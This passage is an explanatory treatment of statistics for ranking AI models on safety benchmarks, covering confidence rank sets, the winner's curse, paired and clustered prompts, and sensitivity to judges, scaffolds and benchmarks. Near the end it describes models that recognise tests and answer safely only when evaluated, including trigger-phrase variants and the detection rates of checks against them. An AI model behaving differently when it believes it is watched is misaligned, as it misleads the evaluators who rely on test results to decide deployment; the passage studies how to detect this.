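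In the five-model example, A fails the test because its lead over B is 0.90 standard errors, below the required 1.96. The models' standard errors differ because they depend on the unsafe rates, but Hung and Fithian's result allows Fisher's exact test for independent counts from equal numbers of prompts. That test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.46. If the observed rates stayed the same, A would pass with about 4,800 prompts per model. A planned test of this pair alone would need the same number, and the simultaneous rank sets would need about twice as many.

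The critical value depends on how the claim is worded. In *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), Sood shows that with two equally precise candidates, a developer can claim that the winner is *at least as good* as the other using a one-sided test at 1.645. If the two are tied, this claim is true whichever model wins. Claiming that the winner is strictly better requires a higher critical value, because in a tie that claim would always be false.

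An evaluator can continue down the ranking, testing the second model against those below it, then the third, and so on until a test fails. The chance of any error in the verified part of the order remains at most 5%. For the lab, this procedure stops immediately because A fails the first test. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that starts from the bottom. It would confirm that E is the least safe, because E and D differ by 3.72 standard errors, and then stop because D and C are too close.

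Painsky notes that any valid best-model set can serve as a verification test, by declaring a winner when only one model remains. A verification test can't serve as a best-model set, because a failed test shows only that the top model's lead is too small, not which rivals could still be the best. A best-model set is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist, though verification is better for supporting a claim about first place. If an evaluator reports both at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%.

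### Leaderboards with many close models

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper, examined how often a leaderboard's top model is really the best. It repeatedly resampled the prompts in benchmark data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. The reported winner was the best model only 0–58% of the time.

The study compares these figures with a nominal 95%, but sorting models by score doesn't guarantee any particular success rate. The percentages also treat a winner as wrong however little it falls short of the best model. A low success rate therefore shows that the label "best" is unreliable, but not that the choice is a bad one. In the five-model example, if the true rates equaled the observed ones, A would come first in about 80% of evaluations. B would come first in most of the others, and its true rate would be 0.6 percentage points below A's.

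The study then applied multiple comparisons with the best, using a bootstrap that resamples prompts for all models together to preserve the correlation between them. The sets reached at least 95% coverage, but on many benchmarks they contained 8 to 35 models. With a set that large, a company has little evidence for preferring the first model to the tenth, and would have to choose on other grounds or test the models in the set further.

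Other studies of AI leaderboards also often found no clear best model. Xu and colleagues found more than one model in the leading tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks, although their tiers don't have a fixed error rate. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages and found that even the top 50 models in a single global ranking were hard to separate statistically.

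Nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes in those data canceled out. If groups of users disagree about which model is better, their votes can cancel even when each group has a clear preference. Collecting more votes would then make the estimate of the global average more precise, but wouldn't show which model is best for any particular group. A company may then learn more by restricting the evaluation to its own users' languages and tasks and computing the best-model set from those results.

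## How safe is the model that came first?

A model can be the safest of its group and still be too dangerous to use. If A's true unsafe rate is 2%, it will give about 20,000 unsafe answers per million questions, whatever its rank. Rank sets and best-model sets only compare candidates with one another, so a company also needs an estimate of the chosen model's unsafe rate. The observed rate is too low on average, because the company chose the model for having a low one. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

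### The size of the winner's curse

Let *b* again be a model with the lowest true rate, θ_b. The lowest observed rate can't be higher than the observed rate of *b*, which equals θ_b on average, so the lowest observed rate is at most θ_b on average. The winning model's true rate is at least θ_b. The winner's observed rate is therefore biased downward, even though each model's observed rate would be an unbiased estimate if the lab had chosen that model in advance.

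The bias is easiest to calculate for *K* equally safe models with independent scores. Let θ be their common true rate, σ the standard deviation of a single result and *n* the number of prompts per model. The lowest observed rate is then expected to be about

θ − κ_K × σ/√*n*,

where κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a true rate of 3% and 1,000 prompts, σ/√*n* is 0.54 percentage points, so the best of ten models is expected to show an unsafe rate of about 2.2%. The lab would be understating the risk by more than a quarter.

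| Equally safe models (true rate 3%) | Expected lowest rate, 1,000 prompts each | Expected lowest rate, 4,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Correlation between the models' scores reduces the bias. If all the models answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all their scores and doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 0.83 to 0.59 points for ten models. The shared error still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower that score as to raise it.

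Real differences between the models also reduce the bias, as Smith and Winkler confirm with simulations in their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if a share *h*² of the variance in measured scores comes from differences in true scores, then on average 1 − *h*² of the winner's lead over the group average is luck.

In the five-model example, the bias would be about 0.2 percentage points if the true rates equaled the observed ones, and about 0.6 if all five models had a true rate of 3%. With ten equally safe models, the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true rate in only about 78% of evaluations. When the interval misses, it nearly always makes the model look safer than it is.

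*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) studies a case where this bias might have misled a government. A US trial of job training in the 1980s found a large gain in earnings, more than $6,500 over two years, at only one of 13 sites. When the Department of Labor tested that site's program at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary 95% interval for the best-looking site contained its true effect less than 82% of the time. But the successful site was far enough ahead of the others that correcting for selection barely changed its estimate, so the winner's curse alone doesn't explain the failure.

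### Testing the winner on new prompts

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model on new prompts. If A answers another 1,000, the ordinary interval from those answers is valid because they played no part in the choice. This takes only a fifth as many answers as the original evaluation of five models. The lab shouldn't pool the old and new answers, though, because with ten equally safe models the pooled rate would still be about 0.4 points too low. If the lab switches to B because A does badly on the new prompts, it is again choosing based on noisy results.

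A lab that can't collect more data can split what it has, choosing the model on 500 prompts and estimating its unsafe rate on the other 500. This makes the estimate unbiased but the choice worse. If the true rates equaled the observed ones, A would come first in about 70% of evaluations with 500 prompts, compared with about 80% with 1,000. In the job-training simulations, using only half the data to choose a site lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by about a quarter.

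Repeating the split many times makes the result depend less on any one random division. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for prompts and programs that developers have tuned on a benchmark. In each split, their method gives every candidate a weight based on its score in one part, then calculates the weighted average score in the other. The resulting interval is for the expected performance of this weighting rule, which can differ greatly from that of the winning model. With the weighting used in their main experiments, A would get 20.5% of the weight and E 19.1%, so the estimate would be close to the average of all five models.

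Reusing the original answers is safe when the lab wants to know whether an update improves the winner, A. Luck in A's original score makes the update look worse, so it tends to prevent false claims of progress. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use an exact test that counts the prompts on which only one of the two versions fails. They prove that if an update is no better than the original, the test approves it at most 5% of the time, provided the developer fixed the training recipe before seeing the selection results. Because A's answers already exist, 256 new answers yield 256 comparisons instead of 128. But the two experiments they planned in advance didn't show that reuse leads to better decisions than a well-calibrated test on new prompts at the same cost.

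### Correcting the interval without new data

A joint interval takes into account that any candidate could have won. The evaluator computes the same intervals as in Klein and colleagues' ranking method, then reports the winner's interval, which for A is 0.9% to 3.1%.

Conditional inference uses only what A's victory reveals about its score. Given B's observed rate of 2.6%, A could come first only by scoring below 2.6%. Its observed rate therefore follows a normal distribution with everything above 2.6% cut off. The upper confidence limit is the true rate θ at which a result of 2.0% or lower would have a probability of 2.5% under this distribution:

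Φ((2.0 − θ)/0.44) / Φ((2.6 − θ)/0.44) = 0.025.

The solution is about 3.4%. Replacing 0.025 with 0.975 gives the lower limit, 1.1%. Replacing it with 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.06%, which is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The interval has 95% coverage among the evaluations that A wins, but it can become extremely wide when the runner-up is close. If B had given 21 unsafe answers instead of 26, A's upper limit would be about 9%.

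Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method unless there is a specific need for the conditional guarantee. The method first computes a joint interval with 99.5% coverage, then applies conditional inference assuming the true rate lies inside it. The total error probability remains 5%, and the hybrid interval is never longer than the joint interval. For A, the hybrid interval runs from 1.1% to 3.3%, and even with the closer runner-up its upper limit couldn't exceed 3.5%.

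| Method | Interval for A's true unsafe rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.1% to 2.9% | Below 95% after selection |
| Joint | 0.9% to 3.1% | 95% on average over possible winners |
| Conditional | 1.1% to 3.4% | 95% among evaluations that A wins |
| Hybrid | 1.1% to 3.3% | 95% on average over possible winners |
| Split sample, if both halves show 2.0% | 0.8% to 3.2% | 95% for whichever model the first half selects |
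| 1,000 new prompts, if they also show 2.0% | 1.1% to 2.9% | 95% among evaluations that A wins |

The intervals for A are similar because its lead over B is moderate. The differences were much larger when Andrews and colleagues selected neighborhoods for economic mobility in 50 commuting zones. The ordinary intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the conditional ones 21.5. Andrews and colleagues also simulated a common alternative, empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior distribution from the data and pulls extreme scores toward the average. Its intervals had coverage as low as 1% in some zones and above 80% in others.

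Joint intervals correct for every candidate, including those that had no real chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, correct only for candidates that could plausibly have won. Their later "zoom correction", from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), does this without dividing the 5% error probability between two steps. It permits larger errors for candidates far behind the leader, because those errors wouldn't change who wins, and this leaves most of the 5% for the close competitors.

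Suppose ten models have equal standard errors, one rival is close to the winner, and the other eight are 14 standard errors behind. In that case, the simplest version of the zoom correction lowers the critical value for the winner's upper limit from 2.81 to about 2.25. The correction works with any correlation between the scores, and its interval approaches the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead. In the five-model example, only E is far enough behind to make a difference, and A's limits change by less than 0.1 points.

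*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* keeps the conditional guarantee but makes the selection partly random. Better scores make a model more likely to be chosen, but the top scorer doesn't always win. In one example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as those from this method. But a company would sometimes have to deploy a lower-scoring model because of a random draw. For a single deployment decision, testing on new prompts is usually better, while hybrid or joint intervals suit published results that nobody can extend.

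### RULER's score adjustments

RULER, the leaderboard report whose rank intervals appeared earlier, also estimates the winner's curse. It measures how far the top model's score in each smaller resample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark. It then averages these excesses, scales the average down because smaller samples are noisier, and subtracts the result from the leader's score.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The two largest adjustments were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment lowered the tied leaders' scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

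To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error for first place was 2.38 points without adjustment and 0.73 with it. These errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark, because scores from half as many tasks are noisier.

The adjustment can also be too large. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the real bias was less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18. RULER corrects for the average luck of whichever model comes first, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for that model's true score. For A, it would add about 0.3 points to the unsafe rate, whereas the conditional estimate adds only 0.06 because it accounts for A's actual lead over B.

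All 14 are benchmarks of capability or answer quality, and there seems to be no comparable study of safety rankings. The bias in points could be smaller for safety tests, because results vary less when failures are rare. But it can still be large relative to the failure rate, as in the example where 3% looked like 2.2%. Outsiders would often lack the data to calculate it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

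### Testing the winner against a limit

Suppose the company will deploy a model only if its true unsafe rate is below 3%. A's observed rate of 2.0% is below the limit, but that alone is weak evidence that its true rate is too. A model whose true rate is one standard error above the limit would still have an observed rate below it in about 16% of evaluations. In those cases, the observed rate would be on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate.

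A proper test starts by assuming that the true rate is 3%. A model would then give 20 or fewer unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts with probability 0.033. If the company had named A in advance, a result this low would be enough to claim a rate below 3% with 95% confidence. It isn't enough when A is picked for coming first, because if all five models had a true rate of exactly 3%, at least one would do this well in about 16% of evaluations.

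With a Bonferroni correction for five models, the p-value must be at most 0.01, so A fails. A would pass only if the limit were about 3.3% or higher.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* derives a simple conditional test, which divides the winner's p-value by the next smallest one. To pass, the result must be at most 0.05. B's p-value for the 3% limit is 0.26, so A's conditional p-value is 0.033/0.26, or about 0.13. A therefore fails this test as well.

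The company could instead test A on new prompts, without a correction. But with 1,000 prompts, a model whose true rate is 2% would pass only about 56% of the time. The company would need about 2,100 prompts to give that model a 90% chance of passing.

### When no failures are observed

A model that gives no unsafe answers may still have a true unsafe rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

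*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A model with zero failures in 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe answers per million. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

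These limits assume that the lab named the model in advance. If it tested ten models and chose one because it had no failures, a Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.005, and the upper limit for 1,000 prompts rises from 0.30% to 0.53%. The correction matters because, among ten models with a true rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 40%. Conditional inference can't establish any limit if two models both have no failures, because their p-values are then equal for every limit and the ratio is always 1.

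## Which sources of error should the confidence set cover?

The standard errors in the five-model example measure how much the scores would vary if the lab drew another 1,000 prompts from the same population and changed nothing else. The scores could also have differed if someone had written other scenarios, the models had happened to give other answers, another AI model had graded them, or the models had run inside different software. A rank set accounts only for the variation included in its standard errors, so two analysts can compute very different 95% sets from the same scores and both be right about the kind of repetition they have in mind.

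### When all models answer the same prompts

So far the five-model example has treated the models' answers as independent, as if each model had its own 1,000 prompts. Most labs give every model the same prompts, and several models fail on some of them. Pairing means comparing two models prompt by prompt, which removes this shared difficulty from the difference between them.

Suppose 15 of the 20 prompts that A answered unsafely also led C to an unsafe answer. Those 15 prompts say nothing about which model is safer. That leaves 5 prompts on which only A failed and 22 on which only C failed. If the models were equally safe, each of these 27 prompts would be equally likely to go either way, so the gap of 17 would have a standard error of √27, or about 5.2. The test statistic is

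(22 − 5)/√(22 + 5) ≈ 3.27,

compared with 2.29 when the lab ignores the pairing. This exceeds 2.81, the critical value for all ten pairs, so the data now resolve the order of A and C. A's simultaneous rank set shrinks from ranks 1 to 3 to ranks 1 to 2. If A and B also share 15 prompts, the remaining counts are 5 against 11 and the statistic is only 1.5, so that pair stays unresolved. B and D, which narrowly missed the threshold before, would need to share only seven.

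Failures that A and C share don't change the gap of 17, but they reduce the number of prompts that add noise to it. Pairing therefore helps most with similar candidates, such as versions of one model, and does little for models that fail on different prompts. Pairing doesn't change the error bars on the individual scores, so readers can't see its effect in a chart of those scores. A developer who publishes only the totals, 20 and 37, leaves out the two numbers readers need for this test.

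In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), six models answered the same questions with and without an added layer of software, which lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Treating all the answers as independent gives an interval from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.2. Grouping the answers by question narrows the interval to a fall of between 0.2 and 1.2 points, which excludes zero.

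### Prompts that resemble one another

Safety prompts often come in families. Somebody writes a scenario, such as an employee asking an assistant to hide a loss from the auditors, and then produces variants of it. A model tends to pass or fail the variants together, so 20 of them contain less information than 20 unrelated prompts. If each family has *m* prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

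√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 50 families of 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors grow by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7. A's lead over D falls from 3.47 standard errors to about 2.0, and D's lead over E from 3.72 to about 2.2. The critical value also rises slightly, from 2.81 to 2.94, because the lab must now estimate the standard errors from only 50 families. Only two of the five resolved pairs remain resolved: A and E, and B and E.

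| Model | Simultaneous ranks, 1,000 unrelated prompts | Simultaneous ranks, 50 families of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 to 5 |

Each additional variant of a scenario adds less information. The 1,000 prompts in this example are about as informative as 345 unrelated ones, and even an unlimited number of variants of the same 50 scenarios would be no more informative than 50/0.1, or 500, unrelated prompts.

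An evaluator can account for both pairing and clustering by calculating the difference between two models' unsafe rates within each family and treating the 50 differences as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √50. A family that is equally hard for both models contributes a difference near zero, so the loss of precision may be smaller than in the table.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. If the lab asks 1,000 prompts once each, the spread of the results already includes this randomness. If it asks 100 prompts ten times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as precise an estimate as 180 independent ones.

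Many researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero and collect one answer per prompt. The result then describes the model at that setting, and a product may use a different one. A temperature of zero also doesn't make results exactly repeatable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues queried models over the internet at that setting in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), and still had to allow for answers that differed from the same model's earlier ones.

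### The unit of sampling

The unit of sampling is what the analyst imagines drawing again if the evaluation were repeated, such as an answer, a prompt or a whole family. Neuhof and Benjamini varied it in their comparison of 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU. They sampled 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with each question in 100 wordings, which gave 570,000 answers per model. The average difference between any two models was the same in every analysis, and only the standard error changed.

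| Unit of sampling | Number of units | What a repetition would change | Marginal rank sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Nothing beyond these questions and wordings | Sharp: the models are clearly separated |
| Wording of the prompt | 100 | The wordings | Similarly sharp |
| Subject | 57 | The subjects and their questions | Blurred: three models could hold rank 4 |

The ranks were less certain because the models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of subjects doesn't explain the uncertainty, since the ranks stayed clear when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 of the wordings.

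The right sampling unit depends on which tasks the claim covers. A company whose product will face the same kinds of task as the test can treat those kinds as fixed and sample prompts within them. If a developer calls a model the safest in general, the claim also covers scenarios that nobody has written yet, so the unit should be the scenario family. Treating single answers as independent gives the narrowest confidence sets but the least useful guarantee.

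A precise overall ranking can also hide subjects in which the models barely differ. The 15 models formed several distinct groups in clinical knowledge but were almost indistinguishable in virology. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three. Neuhof and Benjamini show how to drop such subjects while still controlling the error rate. Dropping them from a safety ranking would be risky, because the models may still differ in subjects where no difference was detected.

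### Ranks for a new task or a particular kind of prompt

Even a precise average rank may be a poor guide to how a model will do on one new task. In a separate paper on leaderboards, Neuhof and Benjamini construct an interval for a model's rank on a new task. Suppose the lab divides its prompts into 19 tasks and computes a 95% marginal rank set for B on each. B's interval runs from the best rank in any of the 19 sets to the worst, and it contains B's true rank on a twentieth task with probability at least 85%.

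To see why, suppose the lab also computed B's set for the twentieth task. If all 20 tasks are random draws from one population, each is equally likely to produce the set that reaches furthest toward rank 1. The chance that the new set extends beyond the other 19 on that side is therefore at most 5%, and the same holds on the other side. The chance that the new set misses B's true rank on its own task is also at most 5%. These three probabilities add up to at most 15%.

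With more tasks, the method can leave out the most extreme sets at each end. Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU example used 47 subjects and took the twelfth most extreme value on each side, which gives fairly narrow intervals but guarantees only 45% coverage. A 90% guarantee, with 5% error allowed in each of the two steps, would require at least 39 tasks, and with exactly 39 the interval would span all the sets.

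These intervals describe how much a model's rank changes from task to task, so testing on more tasks doesn't shrink them toward a single rank. Noisy results on each task can also widen them. In a comparison of 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, two methods had identical intervals, but one had wide rank sets on most datasets, while the other's were narrow on some and wide on others. A company that knows what kind of task it has would learn more from the rank sets for individual datasets.

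The main weakness is the assumption that tasks are drawn at random. Test designers choose tasks deliberately, and a new product may use a model for work unlike any of those tasks.

A company that knows what its prompts look like can instead ask for the ranking on prompts of that kind. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, developed rank sets for this purpose from votes between pairs of answers. They give each model *i* a score that depends on a measurable feature *x* of the prompt,

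θᵢ(*x*) = β₀ᵢ + βᵢ*x*,

and assume that people prefer model *j* to model *i* with probability 1/(1 + exp(θᵢ(*x*) − θⱼ(*x*))). They then compute joint confidence intervals for the score differences at the chosen *x* and derive the ranks from those.

In one example, *x* is prompt length and the data are about 55,000 votes from Arena. As prompts grew longer, the estimated order of five models changed, and the rank sets widened until the data no longer supported an order among several of them. The votes measure preference, but a lab could fit a similar statistical model to data on unsafe answers. The lab should choose *x* before looking at the results, because the guarantee applies to one given kind of prompt at a time. Searching for a prompt length at which a favored model comes first would be another form of selection.

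### When the judge changes

A stricter judge can change a ranking only if it raises some models' unsafe rates more than others', because raising every rate by the same amount keeps the order the same.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of a judge's instructions changes results on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful content. Six models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers using 12 differently worded instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. For comparison, an ordinary 95% interval for a rate of 25% on 400 requests extends about 4 points to either side. Most of the variation came from wordings that were meant to be equivalent. The harmful rate varied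 by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 points in any other category.

The ranking changed less than the rates. On average, two judge instructions disagreed on the order of fewer than one of the 15 model pairs. Most disagreements involved a few pairs. Zhang resampled the requests and checked how often at least two of the 12 instructions put a pair in opposite orders. This happened in 84% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

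The results show stability only at the unsafe end of the ranking, although Zhang describes both ends as stable. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with all 12 instructions. At the safe end, which is the end that matters to a company looking for the safest model, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 swapped places in 52% of resamples.

If a lab regards its judge instruction as one of many it might reasonably have written, it can include the variation between instructions in the standard error. Suppose the difference between A and D has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across instructions. The standard error of a comparison that uses one instruction then rises from 0.81 to √(0.81² + 0.8²), or 1.14 points, and A's lead over D falls from 3.47 to about 2.5 standard errors. Averaging the grades from 12 instructions would raise the lead to about 3.3 standard errors.

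The rest of the scoring procedure can matter just as much. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used the scoring method from each of five benchmarks to grade answers to the prompts from all five. A scoring method includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. For 13 open-source models, the median standard deviation in the unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. This difference is only suggestive, since changing the scoring method had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. One scoring method rated 97% of answers to its own benchmark's prompts unsafe, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared rankings.

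In the remaining combinations, the safest model, a version of Gemma 2, always ranked between 1 and 3, and two models modified to stop refusing requests always ranked between 10 and 13. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. But the extremes were far apart by design, because the comparison included the modified models. Among leading developers' models, the safest few may be nearly tied, and their ranks could then be as unstable as those in the middle of this ranking.

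How a judge scores unclear answers can also change the ranking. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small language models, mostly on benchmarks that give 1 point for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything in between, including gibberish. A model too weak to understand a harmful request can therefore earn half a point without being safe in any useful sense. Ambiguous labels dominated, and the rankings shifted substantially when they scored those labels in other reasonable ways.

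### When the surrounding software changes

Companies usually deploy a model inside software, often called a scaffold, that splits up tasks, calls tools or gets a second opinion. Gringras collected 62,808 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks and analyzed 60,112 of them after exclusions. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds: a loop of reasoning and tool use, a setup in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and "map-reduce", which divides a question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the answers.

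The sycophancy benchmark, which covers five of the models, shows the effect on ranks most clearly. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment with 70 questions, in which the models either chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiple choice | Own words |
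|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 (1) | 32.2 (3) | 42.1 (2) | 75.0 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 (2) | 45.8 (1) | 57.1 (1) | 60.0 (2) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 (3) | 30.4 (4) | 32.1 (3) | 48.6 (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 (4) | 33.4 (2) | 22.1 (4) | 53.6 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 (5) | 29.8 (5) | 15.0 (5) | 29.3 (5) |

The other two scaffolds gave the same order as direct answers. Map-reduce moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first to third, and asking the models to answer in their own words also changed which model came first. Last place was more stable, with Llama 4 Maverick there every time, but under map-reduce it trailed DeepSeek V3.2 by only 0.6 points, too little to establish their order with about 500 questions.

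These changes don't necessarily mean that the models became more or less safe. Map-reduce usually dropped the list of possible answers when it divided up a question. On two other benchmarks, restoring the list recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested. The two answer formats also used different scoring methods. The cause matters less for a deployment decision, because the company needs the ranking in the software it will run. It can treat that software as fixed and test the candidates in it, without widening the rank sets to cover every possible scaffold.

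### When the benchmark changes

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation between answers each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold. This comparison is of little use for judging rankings, because a harder benchmark can lower every model's score without changing their order. Two smaller figures are more relevant: average differences between the models explain 1.5% of the variation, and differences in how the models respond to particular benchmarks explain 1.9%. A model's strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks therefore matter at least as much as its average performance.

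A model's rank on a pooled safety score can depend on which benchmarks the score includes. In Gringras's results, Gemini 3 Pro has a pooled score of 89.6% for direct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 has 85.2%. But Gemini's score omits sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest results, because those answers were mistakenly collected from another version of Gemini. Without sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 94% and rank above Gemini 3 Pro.

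Gringras estimated a reliability coefficient, from 0 to 1, for how well a pooled score would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, and it rises to 0.58 when sycophancy is left out. Five models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether the pooled score is reliable, so these results don't justify choosing a model by it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had far more models. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and sets the probability of a safe answer at

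1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

They estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each benchmark and examined how abilities on different benchmarks were related. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

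Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report separately how stable the top, middle and bottom of the rankings are, but a correlation of −0.7 means that models near the top for refusing harmful requests tend to be near the bottom for answering harmless ones. A wider confidence set would be a poor way to express this, because the two benchmarks measure different things. A lab should publish a ranking for each or justify the weights it uses to combine them.

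Benchmarks can rank models differently even when they use the same name for a type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within one benchmark, the privacy ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. Whether a model ranks as "the safest on privacy" may therefore depend more on the benchmark than on how the model handles private information.

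### Errors that more data do not remove

All the rank sets so far deal with noise, meaning errors that would differ if the evaluation were repeated and that shrink as the lab collects more of the right units. Bias would recur in every repetition, so more prompts make a biased estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

Suppose D recognizes 60% of the lab's prompts as tests and answers all of those safely. Its 48 unsafe answers then come from the other 400 prompts, a rate of 12%. If real users' requests never look like tests and E behaves the same everywhere, D's true rate is 12% and E's is 9%. Yet D leads E by 3.7 standard errors in the evaluation. With 10,000 prompts, the lead would grow to about 11.8 standard errors, and the rank sets would be narrower but would still wrongly place D ahead of E.

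Contamination works in much the same way. If D's training data included the test prompts, D may have learned good answers to them without behaving better elsewhere. Drawing more prompts from the same public list wouldn't reveal this, but testing D on new, unpublished prompts might.

A judge can also favor certain models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six candidates in Zhang's study, and Gringras cites earlier evidence that AI judges prefer their own answers. Grading more answers with the same judge would not remove such a preference. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite research in which judges overestimated the success of attacks on models by a factor of three to four, depending on the model attacked. Errors that differ between models can change their ranking.

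Some forms of test recognition are detectable in the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs this instruction applied throughout the test, and in others it applied only to one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. A model that is cautious only some of the time passes difficult items while failing easier ones, a pattern that can be flagged as improbable using item response theory. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase.

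The check caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary safe one. Ability in those runs typically rose by 1.69 units. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that would cut the chance of an unsafe answer from 9% to 1.8%, enough to move a model like E from last place to first. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these runs, but a newly released model has no earlier results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they used instructed models, and that a model trained to evade such checks might succeed.

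### What a sensitivity analysis can add

A sensitivity analysis shows how large a bias would have to be to change the conclusion. If the lab assumes that bias distorts the difference between any two models by at most δ percentage points, it can extend each confidence interval by δ on both sides. If the assumption is true, the intervals keep their coverage, and so do the rank sets.

In the five-model example, with unrelated and unpaired prompts, the conclusion that A is safer than D holds under a bias of up to about 0.5 points, and the conclusion that E is the least safe holds up to about 1 point. Test recognition in the example above distorted D's rate by 7.2 points, far more than either limit.

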